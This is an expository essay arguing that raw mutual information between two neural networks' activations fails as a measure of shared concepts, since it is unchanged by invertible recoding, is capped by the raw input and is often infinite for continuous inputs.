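# Why raw mutual information fails as a test of shared neural network representations

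## Mutual information and the proposal to compare networks with it

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations for that input. Training adjusts how the layers combine numbers until the final outputs are good, but the middle layers can represent whatever helps produce those outputs. So if two separately trained networks both recognise dogs, nobody knows in advance whether they use the same intermediate concepts.

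Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It fails as a test of whether two neural networks have learned the same concepts, for reasons that have as much to do with its definition as with the networks. The proposal, a natural one, is to show both networks the same inputs, compute the mutual information between their activations, and treat a high value as a sign of shared concepts.

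*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a growing body of experiments in which independently trained networks develop similar internal structure, and a conjecture, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that such networks converge on one statistical model of reality. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that relations among concepts line up across language models, and that surface statistics of words do not account for the alignment. Shared structure also has a practical use. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits a single dictionary of features to four language models, so that a person can label a shared feature in one model and reuse the label in the other three. Whether mutual information could show that networks converge is a separate question.

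*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, which sends one fixed set of inputs through both networks. Each network yields a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not, since the tables may differ in width and the fifth neuron of one network has no special relation to the fifth neuron of the other. Let X be a random input, and let Z_A = f(X) and Z_B = g(X) be the activations that networks A and B produce on it. After training, f and g are fixed functions, so all the randomness comes from X. "Raw mutual information" here means I(Z_A;Z_B), the mutual information between the two whole activation vectors, with no limit on how they might be decoded and without reference to any particular concept.

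A property C of the input, such as "there is a dog in the picture" or "this sentence is in the past tense", counts here as a shared concept if both networks represent it in a form that their own later layers can use. The representation has to be usable because containing the information is not enough. The file on a camera's memory card determines whether there is a dog in the photograph, but we wouldn't say the card has the concept of a dog. Real activations also come without a list of the concepts they represent, so *SharedSAE* had to plant 512 known concepts in synthetic data to check its method.

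### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

Information theory measures uncertainty first, and then treats information as a drop in uncertainty. The entropy of a discrete variable U, one with separate countable values, is

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u),

where the sum runs over the values of U. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely options has about 9.97. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, glosses entropy as roughly the smallest number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value. The conditional entropy H(U|V) is the uncertainty about U that remains, on average, for someone who knows V. Mutual information is the difference:

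I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V) = H(V) − H(V|U).

Mutual information is symmetric and cannot exceed the smaller of the two variables' entropies. The mutual information of a discrete variable with itself equals its entropy. Some authors use natural logarithms and report nats instead of bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

There is a second way to write the same number. Compare the joint distribution p(u,v), which records how often each pair of values occurs together, with the product p(u)p(v), which gives the frequencies the pairs would have if U and V were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, gives

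I(U;V) = Σ p(u,v) log₂ [ p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v)) ].

This is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

Suppose the input is a picture of a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, each with probability 1/4, so that H(X) = 2 bits, one for colour and one for shape. Network A produces a different activation for each picture, while network B responds to shape alone. Each activation of B is compatible with two equally likely activations of A, so H(Z_A|Z_B) = 1 bit. Since H(Z_A) = 2 bits, the first formula gives a mutual information of 1 bit. The second formula gives the same value. Four pairs of activations occur, each with probability 1/4, whereas under independence each would have probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm is 1 bit. If A instead responded to colour alone, the mutual information would be 0. If both networks produced a different activation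 for each picture, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for any pair of networks on these inputs.

Much of the argument about networks relies on the data processing inequality, by which computing a function of a variable cannot add information about anything else. If W depends on U only through V, then I(U;W) ≤ I(U;V), because anyone who has V could compute W. Each layer of a network is a function of the one before, so information about the input cannot increase with depth. Across two networks, Z_B is a function of X, so I(Z_A;Z_B) cannot exceed I(Z_A;X).

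The variables so far have been discrete, but mathematical treatments usually take activations to be real numbers. The sum in the entropy formula then becomes an integral over a probability density, h(U) = −∫ p(u) log₂ p(u) du. This is called differential entropy, and unlike discrete entropy, it is not a count of yes/no questions. A variable spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over half that interval has −1 bit. Doubling every activation of a neuron adds one bit, although the network has learned nothing. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, called the continuous measurement "relative to the coordinate system" (quoted in Ellerman, 2020, *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*).

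Mutual information mostly avoids that defect. For continuous variables it equals h(U) + h(V) − h(U,V), and a change of units shifts the terms by amounts that cancel. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, this formula requires the pair to have a joint density and the differential entropies to be finite. *Beyond Normal* (2023) gives a more general definition that covers the remaining cases. It defines mutual information as the least upper bound of the discrete mutual information between cells, taken over all ways of dividing each variable's range into finitely many cells. Shannon had reached the continuous case by a similar limit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and warned that "a few new effects" appear in the process. One of them matters a great deal here, because two activation vectors computed from the same input often have no joint density.

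### Why anyone would propose it

The simplest reason to compare networks with mutual information is that it detects relationships that correlation misses. Let U take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and let V = U². Their correlation is zero, yet U determines V completely, and their mutual information is 0.92 bits. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used correlation to match individual neurons across image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They then repeated the matching with mutual information in case correlation had missed some forms of dependence. The results hardly changed, and in the first layer seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same. The more general measure added little here, but the comparison was between single neurons, where there may be little nonlinear structure to find.

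Mutual information is even more attractive for comparing whole layers, because nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds to which. If network A has six neurons that respond to faces and network B has five, a one-to-one matching leaves one neuron unmatched, while I(Z_A;Z_B) is calculated from both layers as wholes. Other methods also avoid matching. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one network with the pattern in the other. Mutual information also has meaningful units. A correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself, whereas 5 bits is the information needed to single out one of 32 equally likely possibilities.

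Mutual information also has a sensible maximum. If the activations are discrete and an invertible map turns Z_A into Z_B, then each determines the other and I(Z_A;Z_B) = H(Z_A) = H(Z_B), which means the two networks have all their information in common.

Related ideas have also worked in practice. Ahn, Damianou and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Information Distillation for Knowledge Transfer*, trained a student network with an added reward for mutual information between its layers and those of a teacher network. A fully connected student taught by a convolutional network (the standard design for images) came close to the accuracy of a network with a single convolutional layer. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, compared models that turn text or molecules into vectors. They scored each model by how much its vectors reduce uncertainty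 about the other models' vectors. The resulting ranking agreed closely with performance on real tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 56 language tasks and 0.94 over 31 molecular ones.

These are good results, but they use quantities that are only related to raw mutual information. Ahn and colleagues could not compute mutual information itself, so they trained the student to make the teacher's activations predictable to a small Gaussian model. Darrin and colleagues measured uncertainty relative to mixtures of Gaussians. In both cases the choice of model limits the decoding, and that limit may be why the number is useful.

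### A valid inference and a doubtful one

A low value of mutual information does support a conclusion about concepts. Let C be a discrete property, and suppose that each network's activations suffice to compute it, so that C = a(Z_A) = b(Z_B) for some functions a and b. Then

I(Z_A;Z_B) ≥ I(a(Z_A);b(Z_B)), by the data processing inequality, once on each side,

= I(C;C) = H(C).

If two networks share a concept C in the working sense, later layers in each network can use C, so C is a function of each network's activations. The mutual information between the activations must then be at least H(C), and a lower value rules out sharing. For example, if C is the breed of a dog and there are 1,000 equally likely breeds, H(C) is about 10 bits. If the mutual information is only 3 bits, at least one network's activations do not fully determine the breed.

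The guarantee weakens quickly for rarer properties. A yes/no property that holds for half of all inputs has 1 bit of entropy, while one that holds for 1% has 0.08. The rare features that *SharedSAE* gives as examples occur on 20 to 99 of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A feature that fires on 50 of them has an entropy of about 0.006 bits, so almost no measurement of mutual information would be low enough to rule out that two networks share it. Imperfect readouts also lower the guaranteed minimum. If each network yields a balanced yes/no answer and the two answers disagree on 10% of inputs, equally often in each direction, the minimum drops from 1 bit to 0.53.

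The mutual information must also actually be low, and failing to find a high value does not establish that. Ahn and colleagues fitted their Gaussian model to a student trained without the teacher's help, saw that the model predicted the teacher's activations badly, and took this to indicate low mutual information. But such a model gives only a lower bound, and the true value could be anywhere above it. With a more flexible predictor, they might have found a high value.

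The proposal depends on the opposite inference, from high mutual information to shared concepts. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) makes this inference within a single language model, treating mutual information between a concept's representations in two languages as a sign of how far the model has merged them. Other evidence also supports its conclusion. Correlations between neurons follow the same trend as the mutual information, and any two languages share about a sixth of their 500 most concept-selective neurons. The inference would be much weaker if it relied on mutual information alone.

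The inequality above holds in only one direction. In the coloured-shapes example, where network A distinguishes all four pictures, a network B that responds only to shape has 1 bit of mutual information with A, and so does one that responds only to colour. So does one that only separates {red circle, blue square} from {red square, blue circle}, a distinction few people would call a concept. A defender can fairly reply that nobody expects to identify the shared concepts from one number, and that a rough index, with more bits indicating more sharing, would be enough. But even a rough index rests on three premises.

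One requirement is that the value depends on how the networks encode their concepts, because in the working sense a property that no later layer can access does not count. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) separates what information a representation holds from how it holds it. Mutual information concerns only the former, so any invertible recoding, however tangled, leaves it unchanged. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) deliberately counts two layers as equivalent when an invertible map links them, "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input". That convention is reasonable for tracking the flow of information through a network, though the paper admits that it has "a high cost". It does not suit a test of shared concepts, because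 it ignores the differences in encoding that such a test must detect.

The value must also vary between pairs of networks and with what they have learned. Kornblith and colleagues considered mutual information for comparing representations and judged it "not useful", partly because in a fully invertible network the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) reports a similar result for invertible encoders applied to two halves of each input. The mutual information between the encodings was the same for every setting of the weights, even though the encodings became more useful for classification during training. However, fully invertible networks are unusual, and most real networks have layers that could in principle discard information. Whether mutual information meets this requirement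 in those networks depends on whether they discard enough to change its value.

Finally, the test requires estimating mutual information from a finite sample, though the formulas call for the joint distribution of two vectors that may each have thousands of entries. Shwartz-Ziv notes that exact calculation is feasible for discrete variables and a few well-behaved families of distributions. Almudévar and Ortega list the difficulty of estimation first among their reasons for moving to a different quantity. Large values are the hardest to certify from a sample, and inferring shared concepts from mutual information depends on them.

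## Invertible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged

A test of shared concepts has to depend on how each network encodes its information. Mutual information fails this requirement because it provably stays the same under any recoding that could in principle be undone.

### Two proofs

Let φ be an invertible recoding of U and ψ an invertible recoding of V. The claim is that

I(φ(U);ψ(V)) = I(U;V).

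The shorter proof applies the data processing inequality in both directions. Since φ(U) is a function of U, it cannot carry more information about V than U does, so I(φ(U);V) ≤ I(U;V). Because φ is invertible, U is also a function of φ(U), so I(U;V) ≤ I(φ(U);V). The two quantities are therefore equal. Repeating the argument for V, with φ(U) in place of U, completes the proof.

Mutual information stays the same as long as the recoding sends different activations to different activations, and this only has to hold for activations that actually occur. The recoding need not be smooth or simple, and it can change the number of units, so a map from a layer of 10 units into a layer of 1,000 can qualify. The result also holds however hard the inverse is to compute, which causes most of the trouble with using mutual information to test for shared representations.

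The longer proof covers continuous activations that have a joint density, and it shows what happens to the recoding inside the formula. Suppose that φ and ψ are smooth and have smooth inverses, and write u′ = φ(u) and v′ = ψ(v). Near the point u, the map φ stretches volume by some factor J_φ(u), which is the absolute determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian). Stretching a region thins out the probability inside it by the same factor, so the new densities are

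p′(u′) = p(u) / J_φ(u),

p′(v′) = p(v) / J_ψ(v),

p′(u′,v′) = p(u,v) / [ J_φ(u) J_ψ(v) ].

The joint density picks up the plain product of the two factors because each recoding acts on its own variable only. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the joint density divided by the product of the separate densities, and in that ratio both factors cancel:

p′(u′,v′) / [ p′(u′) p′(v′) ] = p(u,v) / [ p(u) p(v) ].

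Mutual information is the average log of the ratio between the joint density of two activations and the product of their marginal densities. Invertible recoding leaves this ratio the same for every pair of activations, so the average doesn't change. For example, suppose U and V have a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits. Replacing U with e^U lowers the correlation to about 0.69 but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

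This invariance is sometimes useful. *MIM4DD* (2023), which gives the Jacobian proof, presents a method for replacing a large training set with a small synthetic one that has as much mutual information with the original as possible. Nobody can compute that quantity for the datasets themselves, so the method compares a network's feature maps of the two datasets instead. The theorem justifies this as long as the layers in between are invertible.

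### Three bits, stored plainly and scrambled

Suppose that each input is a picture of one object, and that three independent fair coin flips decide its colour c (0 for red, 1 for blue), its shape s (0 for circle, 1 for square) and its size z (0 for small, 1 for large). The entropy of the input is 3 bits. Network A has three units, which store c, s and z as they are. Network B also has three units, but it stores

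b1 = c⊕s, b2 = s⊕z, b3 = c⊕s⊕z,

where ⊕ stands for "exclusive or": the result is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The unit b1, for instance, is on for blue circles and red squares and off for everything else.

| Object | A stores (c, s, z) | B stores (b1, b2, b3) |
|---|---|---|
| small red circle | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| large red circle | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| small red square | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
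| large red square | 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 |
| small blue circle | 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| large blue circle | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 |
| small blue square | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| large blue square | 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 |

The eight patterns in the last column are all different, so B is invertible. The inverse is c = b2⊕b3, s = b1⊕b2⊕b3 and z = b1⊕b3. In b2⊕b3, for example, the shape and the size each occur twice and cancel, which leaves the colour. Each network's activations therefore determine the other's, and I(Z_A;Z_B) = 3 bits. No pair of networks could score higher on these inputs, and network A would get the same 3 bits if compared with an exact copy of itself.

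Comparing single units gives the opposite impression. When s is 0, b1 equals c, and when s is 1, b1 is the reverse of c. Either way, b1 is a fair coin flip, so knowing s leaves b1 as uncertain as before, and I(s;b1) = 0. The other eight pairs also have zero mutual information, because every unit of B mixes at least two of the flips, and learning one leaves another to randomise the result. A search for matching neurons, like the one Li and colleagues ran on image classifiers, would therefore find none.

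Linear regression does no better. The three units of B are independent of one another and c is uncorrelated with each of them, so the best-fitting weights are all zero and the regression predicts ½ for every picture. A linear classifier, which puts a threshold on the weighted sum, can beat chance. If it answers "blue" unless b2 and b3 are both 0, it is right on 75% of pictures, which is the best any linear classifier on B's units can do. On A's units, a single weight is enough for a perfect score.

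Recovering colour from B requires a product, since c = b2 + b3 − 2·b2·b3. One small hidden layer could compute it, so for this recoding B may reasonably be described as one layer away from having the concept of colour. But the mutual information would still be 3 bits however many layers the decoding took. AES, a standard encryption method, is an invertible map on 128-bit blocks once the key is fixed. If somebody stored a network's activations as bits and encrypted them with one fixed key, their mutual information with any other network would not change, though no later layer could make practical use of them without the key.

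### Invertible encoders trained on handwritten digits

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, by Michael Tschannen and colleagues, reports an experimental counterpart to the theorem. The paper is about training networks rather than comparing them. Several successful methods of self-supervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) encode two views of the same image separately and adjust the encoders to increase an estimate of the mutual information between the two encodings. Tschannen and colleagues doubted that mutual information explained why these methods worked.

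The experiment used MNIST images of handwritten digits, each cut into a top half and a bottom half of 392 pixels. One encoder processed the top halves and another the bottom halves. Both were RealNVP networks, which are invertible by design. Each layer leaves part of its input unchanged and uses that part to compute a shift for the rest. Anyone who has the layer's output can compute the same shift again and subtract it to recover the input. The encoders had 30 of these layers, and ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 512 units computed the shifts.

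Both encoders were invertible throughout training, so the true mutual information between the encodings always equalled the mutual information between the two half-images, which is finite because neither half of a digit determines the other. Every setting of the weights was already a global maximum. If training had used the exact mutual information, the gradient would have been zero and the encoders would not have changed.

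Tschannen and colleagues trained the encoders with two standard estimators, InfoNCE and NWJ, each of which gives a lower bound on mutual information. They then tested the encodings by training a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoding of the top half of the image. On raw pixels, such a classifier gets about 85% of test digits right. Over 20 runs with each estimator, both the mutual information estimate and the classifier's accuracy rose during training, and the accuracy passed the raw-pixel baseline. Since the true mutual information was constant, the rise in the estimate came from biases in the estimators.

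The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible to classify linearly. A linear layer on top of the encoder learned to classify the digits, while the encoder learned to push that layer's predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten. The linear layer got ten updates for each encoder update, so the encoder was trained against a strong classifier. The encoder started close to the identity map, with linear classification accuracy near the 85% achieved on raw pixels. As training went on, the accuracy of a separate linear classifier, trained from scratch on the frozen encodings, fell significantly below that level. This encoder is still invertible, so its mutual information with the other half of the image is as high as that of the earlier, more useful encoder.

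In a thought experiment from the same paper, the encoder is a lossless image compressor such as PNG, which needs no training. Decompression recovers the half-image exactly, so the mutual information is again at its maximum. But a linear classifier would probably do worse on the raw compressed bits than on the pixels.

Strictly invertible encoders are a special case, and Tschannen and colleagues also tested networks that could lose information. They started one near the identity map and added the same random noise to both halves of each image, so that discarding any part of the input would lower the true mutual information. Accuracy and the estimate both rose as before, but the encoder became steadily harder to invert because it shrank some directions of its input far more than others. Training to raise the estimate had moved the encoder away from the kind of map that best preserves information.

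In another test, they trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one until both reached the same estimated mutual information, first 2 nats and then 4 (about 2.9 and 5.8 bits). The convolutional encodings gave clearly better classification at both values. Both designs reach about 94% accuracy when trained directly on labels, so the difference was not due to general ability. Two encoders with equal estimates could therefore differ considerably in how usable their encodings were.

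These results come from one easy dataset and one measure, linear classification of digits, so the sizes of the effects might differ elsewhere. But the equality of the true mutual information values is a theorem, and it also applies to comparisons between networks. Because the helpful encoder and the sabotaged one are both invertible functions of the same half-image, any third network must have exactly the same mutual information with each of them, whatever it has learned.

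### What later work has made of the result

Researchers in self-supervised learning have mostly accepted the finding and looked for another explanation of why the methods succeed. Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, point out that InfoNCE works well even though it is supposed to be a loose approximation to true mutual information, which does not work as a training target. If mutual information explained the success, a tighter approximation ought to help. Tschannen and colleagues had found cases of the opposite, in which a more flexible scoring function gave a tighter bound but encodings that barely beat raw pixels. Aitchison and Ganev proposed that InfoNCE instead fits a probabilistic model of the data. They showed that, with unlimited samples and a particular choice of prior, the InfoNCE objective equals that model's log evidence, up to a constant.

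*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) also concludes that mutual information is not the fundamental mechanism. These methods score each pair of encodings, and on the mutual-information account that score should approximate the logarithm of p(x,x′)/(p(x)p(x′)), which can fall without limit for pairs that never occur together. The paper notes that practitioners get better encodings with cosine similarity, even though limiting the scores to between −1 and 1 makes them worse estimates of information.

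In the most direct test so far, *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) compared two training objectives that differ only by a mutual information term. Both reward encodings that spread out and fit an assumed model of how two views relate. Mikulasch and Zenke built six pairs of methods from the two objectives and scored them with linear classifiers. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the added term improved accuracy in three pairs and reduced it in the other three, never by more than 1.2 percentage points. The choice of assumed model and entropy estimator had a clear effect.

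This is good evidence that the extra term contributes little, but it does not show what would happen if training ignored information altogether, because rewarding spread-out encodings already pushes an encoder towards invertibility, and an invertible encoder has the maximum mutual information. Mikulasch and Zenke make this point as part of their explanation. They argue that methods that claim to maximise mutual information succeed because they systematically misestimate it, using predictors too simple to account for an arbitrary recoding.

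Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) still describe self-supervised learning as maximising mutual information. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, they derive two families of training method from a lower bound on mutual information. Many existing methods belong to one of these families, and design choices that had looked like practical fixes turn out to be ways of optimising the bound. The derivation may well be a useful guide to design, but it does little to support mutual information as a measure of what a network has learned, because the bound depends on a scoring function that somebody has to choose. Several of the methods use cosine similarity, which strongly restricts the form of that function. Their disagreement with critics of this view is about how to describe the training objective, and neither side disputes that invertible recoding leaves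 mutual information unchanged.

### The raw input scores at least as high

The data processing inequality also caps the score, since I(Z_A;Z_B) ≤ I(X;Z_B). Replacing network A's representation with the raw pixels therefore cannot lower the score. The same reasoning applies within A, where the first layer has at least as much mutual information with B's last layer as the second layer does, and so on up to the top. Even if two trained networks represent dogs very similarly in their last layers, the pixels would score at least as high with either network as the two networks score with each other.

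In the three-bit world, suppose that A keeps only colour and shape while B keeps only shape and size. A and B share 1 bit, the shape, but the raw picture shares 2 bits with B, even though it is not a network and has learned nothing. Dividing by the largest possible value, so that the score becomes I(Z_A;Z_B)/I(X;Z_B), does not fix this, because the raw picture then gets a perfect 1 and network A gets ½.

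The size of the gap shows what the score responds to. For discrete activations,

I(X;Z_B) − I(Z_A;Z_B) = H(Z_B|Z_A),

which is the uncertainty about B's activations that remains for someone who knows A's. Network A can lower its score only by discarding something that B keeps. Whatever else its layers do to the input makes no difference.

No layer can add information about the label, so layers improve accuracy by selecting and rearranging the information already in the input. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) identifies two requirements in the standard training loss for classifiers: the activations must carry information about the category, and the output stage must turn those activations into good estimates of each category's probability. Raw pixels fully meet the first requirement, but using them directly would leave all the processing to the output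 stage.

Mikulasch and Zenke suspect that, at least in self-supervised networks, rearranging information matters more than selecting which of it to keep. Natural images are estimated to vary in only a few tens of independent ways, while their encodings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they argue that an encoder may discard very little. Its advantage would come from arranging the data so that abstract features are easy to access. If this interpretation is right, mutual information doesn't capture the main thing that such networks learn.

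### Is the invariance a virtue?

It is reasonable to want a measure that ignores recoding, because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the activations z by a matrix W, then for any invertible matrix M it could receive Mz and multiply by WM⁻¹ instead, with the same result. A measure that changed with the coordinates would distinguish between networks that compute the same function.

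Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used this invariance to plot networks with quite different architectures in a single plane. They described each layer by two numbers, its mutual information with the input and with the label.

So a comparison needs some invariance. According to Klabunde and colleagues, a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which two representations count as equivalent, which means it must also distinguish representations that are not equivalent. Swapping neurons preserves equivalence because the next layer can absorb the change in its weights. The scrambling in the three-bit example does not preserve it, because a single unit in the next layer can pick out blue objects from A's units with one weight, but no choice of weights lets it do so from B's units. After the recoding, the next layer must first compute a property that it could previously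 use directly, and the working definition of a shared concept depends on that difference.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognised the problem in their own setting. If a fixed rule gives each of finitely many inputs a yes/no label, the mutual information between input and label equals the entropy of the label. Randomly shuffling the inputs turns a simple rule into a practically random one without changing this value, so mutual information cannot distinguish a simple separation of the inputs from a highly tangled one. Their remedy is to add noise, which makes the value sensitive to the layout of the inputs but also makes it depend on the noise.

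This problem arises in practice, even though ordinary training does not produce ciphers. Every comparison of two vision networks includes a counterexample, the pixels, which always score at least as high as the trained layers even though their concepts are mostly not yet in usable form. Two networks with the same task and similar designs may lay out their information in similar ways, in which case a high value would go along with shared concepts, but assuming this assumes much of what the test was meant to find out. A better measure needs a narrower invariance, though how narrow is disputed. Kornblith and colleagues think that even ignoring every invertible linear map goes too far.

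## Continuous inputs: why the value is usually infinite

An index of shared concepts has to give different values for different pairs of networks, but when the inputs are continuous, mutual information is usually infinite for every pair. Pixel values in a digital image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but there are so many possible images that Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, considers it appropriate to model them as continuous.

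### A network and its own input

Suppose U is uniformly distributed on the interval from 0 to 1 and V is a copy of U, so the two share infinitely many binary digits. Divide the interval into n equal cells. U and V always fall in the same cell, so the mutual information between their cells is log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two cells and 10 bits for 1,024. I(U;V) is the least upper bound of such values, and they grow without limit as n increases, so I(U;V) = ∞.

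The same thing happens when V is an exact function other than a copy. Let Z = f(X) be the activations of a deterministic network. Every pair (x, z) the network can produce satisfies z = f(x), so all the joint probability lies on the graph of f, a thin surface in the space of possible pairs. If x and z are instead drawn independently, each from its own distribution, only one value of z puts the pair on the surface for any given x. When Z is continuous, each single value has probability zero. The surface therefore has probability 1 under the joint distribution and 0 under the product of the marginals.

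We can sort all pairs into two groups, those on the surface and those off it. The group on the surface contributes 1 × log₂(1/0) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the grouped distributions, so that divergence is infinite. Grouping outcomes cannot increase the divergence, so I(X;Z) must be infinite too.

In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove that I(X;Z) can be infinite for any measurable map from X to Z. They study dynamical systems, but the theorem also covers every ordinary network. I(X;Z) is infinite if some set of activations has positive probability although each single activation in it has probability zero, so only part of the distribution of Z has to be continuous. If there is no such set, Z takes at most countably many values, and I(X;Z) is the entropy of Z.

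An infinite value cannot show how much detail a map loses about its input. One family of maps that Bian and Bollt study multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keeps the fractional part. Each output has two possible inputs when d = 2 and a hundred when d = 100. With d = 100, knowing the input to two decimal places gives no information about the output. The mutual information between input and output is infinite for both values of d.

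### What the theorems cover, and the case of ReLU

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard statement of the result for neural networks. It covers deterministic networks with a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid. The activation function is the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Goldfeld and colleagues write that in such networks the mutual information between the input X and a hidden layer is "provably either infinite (continuous X) or a constant (discrete X)".

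For the infinite case, they argue that a continuous input and continuous activation functions produce a continuous hidden layer, then cite a theorem in lecture notes by Yury Polyanskiy and Yihong Wu. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) supply the last step in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. Since Z is a function of X, the data processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Z), and the mutual information of a continuous vector with itself is infinite.

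A hidden layer's activations do not always have a continuous distribution, even when the input does. If the layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions, its activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density. An activation function with a flat stretch can also map a whole range of inputs to a single value. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy limit the short argument to strictly increasing activation functions and to layers no wider than the input. For the general case, their paper and the one by Goldfeld and colleagues both cite Amjad and Geiger's *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018).

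Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;Z) = ∞ for almost every choice of weights, however wide the layer. They assume that at least part of the input's distribution has a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded set. The activation function must either have a continuous, strictly positive derivative or be bi-Lipschitz, meaning it stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors. Tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small positive factor, all qualify. The exceptional weights, such as all-zero weights, have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

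The proof is based on the dimension of the activations. Suppose we divide the space of activations into cubes of side 1/m and record only which cube contains the activation. As the cubes shrink, the entropy of this record grows roughly like d log₂ m, where d is the information dimension of the distribution. (The proof uses the closely related correlation dimension, which is never larger than d.) An input with a density on n-dimensional space has dimension n. Amjad and Geiger show that, for almost all weights, the dimension of a layer's activations is at least the smallest width from the input up to that layer, so it stays positive. But once the input is known, the activation is a single point, which has dimension zero. Knowing the input therefore removes an amount of uncertainty that grows without limit as the cubes shrink.

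The theorem does not cover plain ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy group ReLU with the degenerate cases in their introduction, but later describe its behaviour as slightly different. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which it does differ, using a small ReLU network whose output is 0 below some threshold, then rises along a straight ramp, and then stays flat. If all inputs lie in two intervals, one on each side of the ramp, the output takes only two values and the mutual information is at most 1 bit. If the ramp overlaps either interval, the mutual information is infinite.

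Bian and Bollt's theorem also applies to ReLU networks, although they do not discuss them. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and on each region every layer computes a linear function plus a constant. Suppose X has a density. If X has any chance of landing in a region where the layer's activations vary, those activations take a continuum of values and I(X;Z) is infinite. Otherwise, the activations are constant on every region that X can reach, so the layer takes finitely many values and I(X;Z) is finite.

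### From one network to two

I(Z_A;Z_B) can be finite even when I(X;Z_A) is infinite. The data processing inequality gives I(Z_A;Z_B) ≤ I(X;Z_A), which is no constraint when the right-hand side is infinite. For example, if network A outputs one coordinate of the input and network B outputs another, independent coordinate, each output has infinite mutual information with the input, but the two outputs have zero mutual information with each other. If A is injective, however, Z_A is an invertible recoding of X, so I(Z_A;Z_B) equals I(X;Z_B), which is infinite.

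Most pairs lie in between, with both networks discarding some information. None of the papers above covers this case, so the derivation below extends their argument to it.

Let X have a density on n-dimensional space, and let f and g be smooth. The rank of f's Jacobian, r_A, is the number of independent directions in which Z_A can move when the input changes slightly, and r_B is the corresponding number for g. Stacking f's Jacobian on top of g's gives a matrix whose rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the pair (Z_A, Z_B) can move. Suppose all three ranks are constant across almost all inputs, as they are in tanh and sigmoid networks.

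Locally, Z_A spreads over a surface with r_A dimensions and Z_B over one with r_B. If someone drew the two activations independently, the pairs would spread over r_A + r_B dimensions. The pairs that actually occur fill only r dimensions. When r is smaller, the actual pairs form a set with no volume among the independent ones, like a curve in a plane. That set has joint probability 1 and product probability 0, as the graph of f did before, and so

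r < r_A + r_B implies I(Z_A;Z_B) = ∞.

When r = r_A + r_B, the joint distribution has a density relative to the product of the marginals, and the mutual information is normally finite.

In ReLU networks, the ranks can change from one region to the next, where a region is now a set of inputs on which both networks are affine. Let W be the region that contains the input. Conditioning on W changes the mutual information between Z_A and Z_B by at most H(W), which is finite because there are finitely many regions. So if the rank condition holds in even one region with positive probability, the mutual information over all inputs is infinite.

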